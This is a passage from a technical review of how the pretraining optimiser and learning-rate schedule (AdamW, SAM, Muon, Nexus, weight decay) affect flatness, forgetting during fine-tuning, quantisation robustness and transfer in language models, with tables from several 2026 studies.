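| Share of training spent on annealing | 20% | 5%, the shortest tried |

In the annealing experiment, the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up and then fell to a tenth of its peak. The frontier improved steadily with higher learning rates and with shorter annealing, and similar patterns appeared on the other datasets. The highest rate and the shortest annealing tested gave the best results, so the experiments do not show where either change stops helping. There must be a limit, because a high enough learning rate would ruin pretraining.

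Every run, including those with SAM, used AdamW for its updates, and these changes still made a clear difference to forgetting. So the results do not show that models trained with one standard optimiser forget less than those trained with another. They do show that differences in learning rate or annealing schedule can distort a comparison between optimisers. Tuning each optimiser for the lowest pretraining loss does not solve the problem, because the settings with the lowest loss were not the ones with the least forgetting.

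Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained larger models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, without annealing the learning rate. They fine-tuned each model on Tülu-3 at a wide range of learning rates, then averaged its scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table compares a constant learning rate with the best of six annealed schedules, chosen separately for each column.

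| Model | Pretraining loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning (points) | Benchmarks after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Models pretrained with a constant learning rate were worse before fine-tuning and slightly better afterwards. The same happened when pretraining had a second stage on higher-quality data. Keeping the learning rate constant in both stages gave a gain of 0.8 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion.

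Yano and colleagues also measured the Hessian trace of the 1-billion-weight models, which was two to three times higher after annealing than with a constant rate. Across the schedules, the trace had a correlation of −0.709 with the score after fine-tuning, so sharper models tended to score lower, though they note that the sample was small. They did not match the models by pretraining loss, and the flatter model also fitted the pretraining data less well. The scores after fine-tuning combine new skills with old knowledge, so they do not show which improved.

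### Rounding the weights and adding noise

The formula for forgetting holds for any small change to the weights, not only fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues also tested 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values, and random Gaussian noise.

For models with 60 million weights and 24 billion tokens of pretraining, quantisation raised the pretraining loss by 0.14 after AdamW and 0.08 after SAM. The increase was much greater at high token budgets, where SAM reduced it by a factor of two to three. SAM models also degraded less when Watts and colleagues added noise. Higher peak learning rates and shorter annealing made models more robust to both quantisation and noise.

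In the noise experiment, Watts and colleagues set the noise in each layer in proportion to the overall size of that layer's weights. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 would therefore not change the average damage, so SAM's advantage in this test cannot come only from a different balance of scale between layers.

A later study found weaker effects. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, continued the pretraining of two existing models, Pythia with 70 million weights and GPT-2 with 124 million, using ordinary and sharpness-aware versions of SGD, AdamW and Muon. They then quantised the models to 4 bits:

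| Method | Rise in perplexity, Pythia (%) | Rise in perplexity, GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| AdamW with SAM | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| Muon | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Muon with a SAM-like step | 10.2 | 3.4 |

SAM did not help SGD on either model. It appeared to help Muon on GPT-2 only because the model trained with SAM was slightly worse before rounding. After rounding, perplexity was almost identical with and without SAM. However, this training added only about 0.4 billion tokens to the models' original pretraining. Watts and colleagues used SAM for far longer and found the largest benefits in their longest runs, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

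### A test on a larger model

SAM doubles the computation, a serious drawback in large-scale pretraining. Because annealing seemed to matter most, Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-weight model with AdamW and switched to SAM only for the final 10% of the run, when the learning rate was falling. This gave a better frontier on StarCoder than using AdamW throughout and increased the computation by only about 10%.

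They then applied the idea to OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it for another 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, using AdamW in one run and SAM in the other. The AdamW model then averaged 43.2 on ten general benchmarks, and the SAM model averaged 42.9.

Next, they fine-tuned both models on four datasets, choosing settings that gave the two models matching fine-tuning losses. Here they measured forgetting as the drop in average benchmark score, using 43.2 as the starting score for both models, which slightly favoured AdamW.

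| Fine-tuning data | Forgetting with SAM, compared with AdamW |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% less |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% less |
| Tülu-3 (instruction following) | 35% less |
| MusicPile (music) | no improvement |

Watts and colleagues describe SAM as more robust on all four datasets in one passage, but their conclusion names MusicPile as an exception. The exception is surprising because MusicPile was one of the two datasets with the largest gains in the smaller models. They do not know which properties of the new data determine whether lower sharpness helps.

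The quantisation result is also less general than it looks. After rounding to 4 bits, the average score fell to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. Measured from the AdamW model's starting score, the fall was 40% smaller with SAM. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average fall, measured the same way, was 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM, or about 17% less.

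Even so, the test is encouraging. SAM training reduced forgetting on three of the four datasets, although it covered only about 1% as many tokens as the model's earlier pretraining. But the test compared only one pair of models, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

### Is lower curvature the reason?

Watts and colleagues tested whether the formula described their own models, which had 60 million weights and were fine-tuned on StarCoder. For each run, they used the Hessian and the actual change in the weights to predict the pretraining loss, then compared the prediction with the loss they observed.

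The prediction was usually too high. It was close to the observed loss when the fine-tuning learning rate was low or pretraining had been short, and became less accurate as either increased. It was also more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models and, among AdamW models, for those pretrained with a higher peak learning rate. The likely reason is that the real loss rises more slowly than a parabola once the weights have moved far enough.

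The formula can explain why flatter models should forget less, but it works better as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as an estimate of its size. Lowering this limit does not guarantee that the actual loss falls, and the limit was loosest for the AdamW models with long pretraining, which forget most.

Watts and colleagues also checked whether the interventions lowered curvature along the fine-tuning path, since the trace or the largest eigenvalue could fall without that curvature changing. They measured directional sharpness along each model's own change in weights, at one fine-tuning learning rate. This sharpness rose with the length of pretraining for both methods, but it rose more slowly with SAM and was always lower. It also fell steadily as the peak learning rate of AdamW increased.

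They conclude that the models forgot less because they were flatter along the fine-tuning path, not because fine-tuning moved them a shorter distance. The measurements support the first claim better than the second, because lower directional sharpness alone does not show that the distance stayed the same. Each model also has its own fine-tuning path, so low directional sharpness can mean either that the whole region is flatter or that fine-tuning happened to move in a flatter direction.

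This is still much stronger evidence that flatness reduces forgetting than the earlier comparisons on artificial text. SAM, higher learning rates and shorter annealing all reduced forgetting, though they work in different ways. The results also held when the weights were rounded or had random noise added, which involves no new task. But each intervention probably changes other properties of a network besides its curvature, as SAM did in the earlier experiments on small networks. A more direct test would check whether models from different interventions forget equally when they have the same directional sharpness.

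Developers can also reduce forgetting without changing pretraining, by changing the path that fine-tuning takes. Elastic weight consolidation, an established method, penalises moving the weights that matter to the old task, which it identifies using the Fisher information. In the formula, it lowers forgetting by changing Δ, while SAM changes H. Watts and colleagues combined the two on StarCoder and MusicPile, and the SAM models still had a better frontier than AdamW models with the same penalty.

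Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning can also help. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned overtrained language models in two such ways. One moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, and the other kept a fixed share of pretraining examples throughout. Both reduced the damage from overtraining compared with an abrupt switch, while keeping strong performance on the new task. An overtrained model's fragility therefore depends partly on how developers fine-tune it, and flatter pretraining is one of several remedies.

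## Does the pretraining optimiser change transfer, and is flatness the reason?

Networks pretrained with Muon tend to do better on new tasks than networks pretrained for equally long with Adam or SGD. The gain is usually small, and in language models much of it may come from Muon's lower pretraining loss. Showing that flatness explains any of the gain would require measuring flatness and varying it while holding the network's other properties fixed, which none of the four 2026 studies below does. Three explain transfer without flatness, and the fourth found a large fall in sharpness alongside other changes.

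### Muon against Adam and SGD

Ruan and colleagues pretrained two image networks on ImageNet with each of the three optimisers. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 11 million weights, and ViT-S is a vision transformer with 22 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and kept the settings with the best ImageNet accuracy. Then they froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on each of four other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

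| Network | Optimiser | Satellite images | Flowers | Food | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 94.5 | 82.8 | 66.7 | 49.2 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 94.7 | 84.8 | 68.7 | 52.5 | 75.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 94.9 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 75.6 |
| ViT-S | Adam | 95.6 | 84.6 | 71.6 | 44.8 | 74.1 |
| ViT-S | SGD | 95.5 | 84.7 | 69.2 | 40.4 | 72.4 |
| ViT-S | Muon | 95.8 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 46.4 | 75.0 |

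Muon came first in all eight comparisons, but its lead over the runner-up was only 0.1 to 1.7 points. In five of them, the lead was about equal to or smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The choice between SGD and Adam mattered more. SGD beat Adam by 1.8 points on average in the ResNet and lost to it by 1.7 points in the transformer.

For language, they pretrained models with 124 and 354 million weights on web text, using Adam or Muon. They left out SGD because it trains such models poorly. They then fine-tuned every weight on three sets of instructions and answers, always with Adam, and measured perplexity on unseen answers (lower is better).

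| Model | Pretraining optimiser | Alpaca | Dolly | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | Adam | 16.25 | 8.99 | 51.91 |
| 124 million weights | Muon | 15.12 | 8.61 | 45.75 |
| 354 million weights | Adam | 12.53 | 7.85 | 27.28 |
| 354 million weights | Muon | 12.23 | 7.62 | 26.68 |

Pretraining with Muon lowered perplexity by 4 to 12% in the smaller model and by 2 to 3% in the larger one. The smaller model's results varied a lot between its three runs, and the larger model had only one run. The image tests measure the quality of frozen features and the language tests measure how well the model learns new tasks, so neither measures retention.

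### Equal budgets are not equal losses

Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same number of epochs or tokens, but did not match the networks by pretraining loss. Muon usually trains faster, so it probably had a lower loss after the same number of tokens. On web text with deliberate typing errors, Muon's perplexity was about 5% lower at both model sizes. For the larger model, that is a bigger lead than the 2 to 3% it had after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning advantage may just be what remained of a better fit to the pretraining data.

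In their work on Nexus, a modification of AdamW, Chen and colleagues also compared AdamW and Muon at equal pretraining loss. They pretrained models with 3 billion weights using each optimiser and plotted the average loss on benchmark questions against the pretraining loss at many checkpoints. The two curves were almost identical. The final Muon model had a lower pretraining loss (1.577 against 1.606) and a higher average benchmark accuracy (39.4% against 37.1%), and the lower loss seemed to account for the higher accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same pattern for different settings of AdamW.

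This comparison is the closest thing to an equal-loss test of Muon against Adam in language models, and it gives no sign that Muon's solutions are better in ways the loss doesn't measure. It does not contradict the image results, because it involves no fine-tuning or linear probes.

### Does Muon help because it learns more varied features?

To measure how widely features spread over directions, which is their explanation for Muon's advantage, Ruan and colleagues collect a layer's outputs for many inputs into one matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Direction i has the share qᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ², and

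effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Effective rank roughly counts the directions that the features use. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Effective rank describes the network's internal outputs, not how the loss responds to weight changes, so a high value does not imply a flat minimum.

| Network | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
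| ViT-S | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| Language model, 124 million weights | 11.12 | – | 16.00 |
| Language model, 354 million weights | 28.34 | – | 29.67 |

Averaged over layers, Muon had the highest effective rank in every network. But effective rank does not correctly order the other two optimisers by transfer. In ViT-S, SGD's effective rank was almost twice Adam's, yet SGD transferred worse on three of the four datasets. Ruan and colleagues also did not vary effective rank on its own, so the evidence that it causes better transfer has the same gap as the evidence for flatness. They did not measure sharpness.

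They do prove a version of their account for a simple case, and there the comparison is at equal loss. A linear classifier has to tell apart classes that fall into groups, such as breeds of dog and breeds of cat. Each input has one feature of strength a that marks its group and another of strength b, at least as strong, that marks its class. The weights start at zero and training uses tiny steps without momentum. Let ρ be how much more strongly the classifier separates the groups than the classes within a group. With n classes per group,

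Muon: ρ = √(1 + a²n/b²)

Adam: ρ = 1 + an/b

Adam's ρ is always larger, so Adam relies more on the group feature. Ruan and colleagues prove that, at any loss, a larger ρ means a lower effective rank and a smaller margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes). With many groups and classes, Muon also beats plain gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small.

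This case is simple enough to calculate the flatness too. For an input x, the Hessian trace is ‖x‖²(1 − Σpⱼ²), where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. Suppose there are two groups of two classes, a and b both equal 1, and training stops when the correct class has a probability of 0.7.

| | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1.73 | 3 |
| Effective rank | 2.59 | 1.82 |
| Margin | 1.60 | 1.29 |
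| Hessian trace | 0.955 | 0.934 |

Muon's solution is slightly sharper as measured by the trace. Muon spreads the remaining 0.3 of probability more evenly over the wrong classes, which increases both the margin and the trace. So flatness cannot explain Muon's advantage in the one setting where Ruan and colleagues prove one.

### Does Nexus help because it brings minima closer together?

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Chen and colleagues point out that two networks can have the same average loss over these sources even when one is close to the best weights for each source and the other lies between best weights that are far apart. They call being near each source's best weights "closeness", and expect the first network to do better on a new task.

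Let θ be the pretrained weights and θ_T the nearest minimum of the new task's loss L_T. Then

L_T(θ) = L_T(θ_T) + ½‖θ − θ_T‖² κ

where κ is the directional sharpness of the new task's loss between the two points. The formula has the same shape as the one for forgetting, but the curvature belongs to the new task instead of to pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, a network can have a lower loss on the new task for three reasons: the minimum is lower, the distance to it is shorter, or the curvature is lower.

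Their main theorem isolates the distance. It treats every task's loss as a bowl with the same curvature a and assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the K pretraining sources. The minima of the tasks scatter around their average with variance σ². Among regions with the same expected pretraining loss C, the expected loss on the new task is

C + aσ²/K

With a = 1, K = 2 and C = 1, the new-task loss is 1.2 in a region with σ² = 0.4 and 1.02 in one with σ² = 0.04. With 50 sources, the difference shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.007. Flatness does not contribute to this difference because the theorem holds the curvature fixed.

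Finding the minimum for every source during training would take far too much computation, so Nexus encourages the gradients of different batches to point in similar directions instead. Each update goes as follows:

1. Make a copy of the network.
2. For each of several small batches, compute the gradient at the copy's current weights and move the copy a short, fixed distance downhill.
3. Subtract the copy's final weights from the original ones and give AdamW the difference as if it were the gradient.

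After the copy has taken a step on one batch, the gradient for the next batch changes slightly, by approximately −γH₂ĝ₁, where γ is the length of the step, H₂ is the Hessian for the second batch and ĝ₁ is the first gradient scaled to length one. Averaged over the possible orders of the batches, these changes approximately push the weights towards places where the gradients agree. SAM also takes its gradient at a displaced point, but it moves uphill on the same batch, whereas Nexus moves downhill on other batches. Nexus is not designed to seek flatness. It needs no extra gradient computations, and training took 0.6% longer for a model with 1 billion weights and 2.5% longer for one with 3 billion.

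Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times for the smaller model and twice for the larger one:

| Model | Method | Pretraining loss | Average loss on benchmarks | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | AdamW | 1.818 | 1.786 | 22.4 |
| 1 billion weights | Nexus | 1.818 | 1.756 | 24.1 |
| 3 billion weights | AdamW | 1.607 | 1.631 | 37.4 |
| 3 billion weights | Nexus | 1.602 | 1.609 | 40.3 |

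The differences are much larger than the variation between runs, but results on single benchmarks are less stable. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the larger model scored 44% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus. When Chen and colleagues used a different learning-rate schedule, it scored 60% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus, although the average loss on the benchmarks was still about 0.03 lower with Nexus.

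They also fine-tuned two of the larger models on instructions, at one learning rate. The Nexus model's loss on the fine-tuning data was 0.008 lower than the AdamW model's before fine-tuning and 0.007 lower afterwards, so Nexus kept its lead but did not learn the new task faster. Nexus showed no sign of better retention either, as fine-tuning raised the loss on a separate collection of text by 0.016 for Nexus and 0.015 for AdamW.

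### Closeness and flatness changed together

Of these four studies, Chen and colleagues' has the most relevant measurement of flatness. They tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues while pretraining the 1-billion-weight model. At step 50,000, the largest eigenvalue was 8.330 with AdamW and 1.609 with Nexus, about a fifth as large. The averages of the top 4 and top 16 eigenvalues were also lower with Nexus throughout training. They write that the separate contributions of closeness and flatness to the gains "remain to be understood".

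Flatness therefore changed a great deal, but it was not the only thing that changed. The theorem about closeness assumes fixed curvature, but curvature changed in the actual training. The eigenvalues are also not corrected for the scale of the weights, so part of their fall could come from scale.

Their measurements of distance suggest that closeness is not the whole explanation. Starting from each 3-billion-weight model, they ran gradient descent on each task to find a nearby minimum and measured how far away it was. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the distance was 3.775 for AdamW and 3.766 for Nexus, which makes the squared distance about 0.5% smaller. If the other two quantities in the formula stayed the same, the distance term would also fall by 0.5%. For that to explain the 0.028 drop in loss, the term would have had to start at about 5.9, but the whole loss was only 1.054.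 Closeness alone also fails to explain the results on a coding benchmark and a set of hard science questions. It could explain the result on GSM8K, where the distance fell by 2.7%.

If these distances are accurate, Nexus must have reached a lower minimum, lower curvature, or both on most tasks, but the experiment does not show which. The largest eigenvalue of the pretraining loss's Hessian in one model is a poor guide to the curvature of a different loss, along a particular direction, in another model.

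Chen and colleagues also halved AdamW's batch size. At equal pretraining loss, this gave a lower benchmark loss than the usual batch size, though not as low as Nexus gave late in training. In theory, smaller batches move the weights towards flatter regions faster, so the result is consistent with flatness helping transfer. But Chen and colleagues report eigenvalues only for the main AdamW and Nexus runs, and the smaller batches also made the pretraining loss worse.

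### A single setting can change transfer too

Han and colleagues, discussed earlier, kept AdamW throughout and changed only the weight decay. Their clearest case is a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the models with 0.3 and 1.0 were both noticeably better than the one with 0.1, even though their pretraining loss was higher.

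To check whether the pattern was a side effect of other settings, Han and colleagues took a model trained for less time and also varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay still did better, although a weight decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining. Each group had at most ten models, and Han and colleagues treat the correlations between pretraining loss and later accuracy as suggestive only.

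Their measurements support the three mechanisms mentioned earlier:

- **Features that are easier to separate.** They trained linear probes to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Accuracy was generally higher at every layer in models with stronger weight decay, and it correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning.
- **Simpler attention.** The product of the query and key matrices, which determines how much attention tokens pay to each other, lost about half its rank at a weight decay of 1.0. At the usual 0.1 it stayed close to full rank.
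- **Less overfitting.** The gap between the loss on unseen text and the loss on the training text shrank steadily as weight decay rose.

These are plausible, but weight decay changed all three at once, and the study did not test flatness as a mechanism. It therefore cannot show whether the stronger weight decay made the models flatter, or whether flatness helped.

The second mechanism is also in some tension with Ruan and colleagues' account, which links better transfer to higher rank. The two do not directly conflict, because one concerns the rank of attention weights and the other the rank of a layer's outputs. But together they rule out the simple claim that higher-rank networks transfer better.

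Ruan and colleagues pretrained their language models without weight decay, whereas Han and colleagues got the best results after fine-tuning when they had pretrained with a weight decay of 0.3 to 1.0. Muon's lead over Adam could be larger or smaller at those values.

### The balance between layers

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, trace differences in fine-tuning to the relative size of the weights in different layers before pretraining. Their model is a linear function with one coefficient β for each input feature, which the network stores as

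β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

where w⁺ and w⁻ are weights in the first layer and v⁺ and v⁻ are weights in the second. Both first-layer weights start at w₀ and both second-layer weights at v₀. The overall scale is c = w₀² + v₀², and the relative scale is λ = (w₀² − v₀²)/c. A value of λ near −1 means that the first layer starts much smaller than the second.

Pretraining runs until the error is zero. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues replace each of the two first-layer weights with their sum and reset the second-layer weights to a fixed value, much as people replace the last layer of an image classifier. The network's function is then zero again, but the first layer still carries information about the pretraining task.

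They prove that fine-tuning selects, among all the coefficients that fit the new data, those with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on each coefficient depends on a number s. If the second-layer weights restart at zero, it is

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β₀/c)²))

where β₀ is the coefficient that the feature had after pretraining. A larger s makes the feature cheaper to use, so fine-tuning prefers features that the network already relied on. The size of s also affects the shape of the penalty. When s is large, the penalty grows like the square of the coefficient, which favours spreading the answer over many features. When s is small, it grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favours using few.

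For example, let c = 0.01 and let the pretrained features have β₀ = 1, while new features have β₀ = 0:

| | Equal layers (λ = 0) | Small first layer (λ = −0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a coefficient of 1 on a pretrained feature | 0.23 | 2.15 |
| Penalty for a coefficient of 1 on a new feature | 1.81 | 4.11 |
| Saving from splitting that coefficient over two pretrained features | 48% | 16% |

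Both networks are biased towards pretrained features, but the one with equal layers uses many of them, while the one with a small first layer is more likely to use only a few. Anguita and colleagues conclude that a small first layer helps when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features. More generally, they find a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, and the relative scale of the layers determines how far a network can do both.

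In this model, λ changes fine-tuning without changing flatness at the end of pretraining. Once the error is zero, the curvature that each feature contributes is proportional to the sum of its four squared weights. With very small training steps, that sum is 2√(c² + β₀²), which does not depend on λ. Two networks that differ only in λ therefore finish pretraining with the same function, the same loss and the same nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, and then learn different solutions to the new task. The largest eigenvalue and the trace could not be used to predict which will do better.

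This model is linear, and the difference appears only because fine-tuning resets the second layer, which people usually don't do with language models. Anguita and colleagues report that the same starting scales also affect fine-tuning in ResNets trained on small photographs and house numbers, and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. They vary the starting weights, not the optimiser, but optimisers also affect the balance between layers, as SGD and sign descent did in the two-weight network. Networks trained with Muon and Adam could therefore fine-tune differently because of layer balance, even if they had equal loss and flatness.

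## Should fine-tuning use the same optimiser as pretraining?

Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser usually makes a model forget less, but it does not reliably make the fine-tuned model better. In small language models, full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on every dataset tried. In models with about a billion weights, matching the optimisers made almost no difference to benchmark scores after short pretraining, though it seems to have helped after longer pretraining. Curvature could explain why matching reduces forgetting, but the paper that argues for this assumed the curvature instead of measuring it.

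### How one model can be both flat and sharp

The forgetting formula, ½‖Δ‖²κ(Δ; H), depends on the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. The fine-tuning optimiser helps set that direction, so the same pretrained model, with the same Hessian H, can be flat for one optimiser and sharp for another.

Take a network whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned the right output for one pretraining input, and fine-tuning must now raise its output for the new input (2, 1) by 1. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, raises both weights by 1/3. Muon raises them by 0.4 and 0.2. Both fit the new task exactly, but the damage to the old one depends on what the pretraining input was:

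| Pretraining input | Largest eigenvalue | Curvature along sign descent's move | Curvature along Muon's move | Rise in pretraining loss, sign descent | Rise in pretraining loss, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, −2) | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

With the first input, sign descent forgets nothing and Muon forgets a little, and with the second it is the other way round. The largest eigenvalue is the same for both optimisers in each row, so it cannot predict which forgets less.

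The example does not show that matching the optimisers helps, because its Hessian depends only on the pretraining input and is the same whichever optimiser did the pretraining. Matching helps only if an optimiser tends to leave low curvature in the directions it later takes in fine-tuning. That is possible in a deep network, where the inputs to each layer depend on the weights of the layers before it.

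Qu and colleagues extended their theorems on max-norm and spectral-norm solutions to fine-tuning, and the extension has the same gap. It shows that each optimiser fits the new data with the smallest change to the starting weights, measured in its own norm, whichever optimiser produced those weights. Qu and colleagues say the mismatch still lacks a theoretical explanation.

### What a mismatch costs

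Qu and colleagues credit *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) with the first report of a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers. The penalty was not consistent even in that paper, which, according to *MuonAll* (2025), found Muon on par with AdamW when fine-tuning a public pretrained model.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens of web text, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned Adam so that the two models had similar scores on a set of general benchmarks (0.21 for Muon and 0.19 for Adam). They then fine-tuned each model with each optimiser on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the perplexity on unseen articles as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, at the best learning rate for each combination, averaged over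 three runs. Lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

In full fine-tuning, both models did better with the optimiser used to pretrain them. Switching raised perplexity by about 3% for the Muon model and 1% for the Adam model. The choice of pretraining optimiser mattered at least as much. Even with the switch, the Muon model reached a perplexity of 14.84, slightly better than the 14.95 that the Adam model reached without it.

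A mismatch also lowered the best learning rate. Qu and colleagues plotted perplexity against the learning rate and found that mismatched pairs had higher perplexity and did best at lower rates. For Adam, the best rate was 0.03 on the model pretrained with Adam and 0.009 on the model pretrained with Muon. For Muon, it was 0.5 on the Adam model and 0.9 on the Muon model, the highest rate they tried. They conclude that a mismatched model is more sensitive to the strength of the updates, which damage what it learned in pretraining.

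Higher curvature along the mismatched optimiser's path would produce this pattern, but Qu and colleagues measured stable rank rather than curvature. Stable rank was notably higher in the Muon model's attention weights throughout pretraining. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so a matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has a stable rank of 20/16 = 1.25, and one with two equal singular values has a stable rank of 2. Like effective rank, it does not measure flatness.

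### Muon on a larger model pretrained with Adam

Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers pretrained with AdamW, on 100,000 mathematics examples. They tested it on GSM8K, the set of school problems, then did the same for programming with a different dataset. To measure forgetting, they gave the mathematics models five tests of common sense and general knowledge, on which the original model averaged 63.5%.

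| Method | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | General tests after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Adam | 61.66 | 35.57 | 56.8 |
| Full, Muon | 57.37 | 34.35 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.64 | 27.85 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.57 | 29.47 | 56.9 |

With full fine-tuning, models trained with Muon learned less mathematics than those trained with Adam and forgot more. Training too gently would have reduced both learning and forgetting, so Muon's updates did extra damage.

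The damage may have come from how far the weights moved. During mathematics training, the Muon model's weights moved 2.4 times as far from their starting point as the Adam model's. By the forgetting formula, this would cause 5.6 times as much forgetting if the curvature along the two paths were the same. Scores on the general tests fell by 8.1 points with Muon and 6.7 with Adam, a ratio of only 1.2. Test scores are not losses, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in distance is more than enough to account for the extra forgetting, and the curvature along Muon's path may have been lower.

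The distance the weights move depends on the learning rate, and Qu and colleagues chose the rate that was best for learning, which was five times higher for Muon than for Adam. When they fine-tuned the model on general instructions instead, Muon moved the weights less than Adam did, and the two scored almost the same. A fairer test of forgetting would compare the optimisers over a range of learning rates.

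### Matching over a range of learning rates

Liu, Wang and Zhang pretrained two versions of GPT-2 with about 123 million weights on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and one with Muon. They then fine-tuned each version with AdamW, Muon and SGD on three datasets: Alpaca (instructions), MetaMathQA (mathematics) and Magicoder (programming). For each optimiser they tried four or five learning rates, saved the model at several points in each run, and plotted the learning-forgetting frontier, measuring forgetting by the loss on unseen web text.

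In all six comparisons between AdamW and Muon, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser gave the better frontier between learning and forgetting. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning. AdamW also gave the best frontier for Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, when fine-tuned on MetaMathQA. A model pretrained with Muon was not tested at that size because no suitable one was publicly available. These results are the best evidence that matching the pretraining optimiser reduces forgetting, because the advantage does not depend on picking one learning rate.

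Their weights also differed in stable rank, which averaged 65.75 across the layers of the AdamW model and 114.72 across those of the Muon model. Muon may not give the higher stable rank in every kind of network, since the order was reversed in the small vision transformer mentioned earlier.

### The curvature argument

Liu, Wang and Zhang base their explanation on activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They describe an optimiser as a rule that picks, from all steps of a given size, the one that lowers the loss most. Optimisers differ in how they measure size. For Muon, the size of a matrix A is the largest value of ‖Ax‖₂/‖x‖₂ over all inputs x. For sign descent, it is the largest value of ‖Ax‖_∞/‖x‖₁, where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among a vector's entries and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. They treat AdamW as related to sign descent.

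They argue that each optimiser therefore acts like a penalty on the corresponding measure of a layer's input. Penalising ‖x‖₁, as AdamW would, is known to produce sparse vectors, in which a few entries are much larger than the rest, so AdamW should produce sparse inputs. They measured sparsity with the ratio ‖x‖₁/(√d‖x‖₂), where d is the length of the vector. The ratio is 1 when all entries have the same size and lower when a few dominate. Activations were much sparser with AdamW than with Muon, especially the inputs to layers. Two other optimisers they built from different measures of size also followed the predicted pattern.

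The link from activations to forgetting rests on four assumptions:

- Forgetting in one layer is proportional to the average of ½‖ΔWx‖², where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights and x is a layer input from the pretraining data. To get this, they drop the gradient term, treat the layers separately, replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, and keep only the part of it that depends on the inputs.
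- For a suitable measure of size, the change ΔW acts on typical inputs about as strongly as its size allows.
- The loss on the new task falls in proportion to the change in the weights.
- Pretraining makes the inputs small by the optimiser's own measure, and fine-tuning does the same for ΔWx.

From these they prove that a fine-tuning optimiser which measures inputs in the same way as the pretraining optimiser causes, up to a constant factor, as little forgetting as possible for a given amount of learning. The theorem therefore cannot rank two optimisers whose forgetting differs by less than that factor. The formal statement also covers only alternatives that measure outputs by ‖·‖₂ or by something stricter. This includes using Muon to fine-tune a model pretrained with AdamW, but not the reverse, because AdamW measures outputs by their largest entry.

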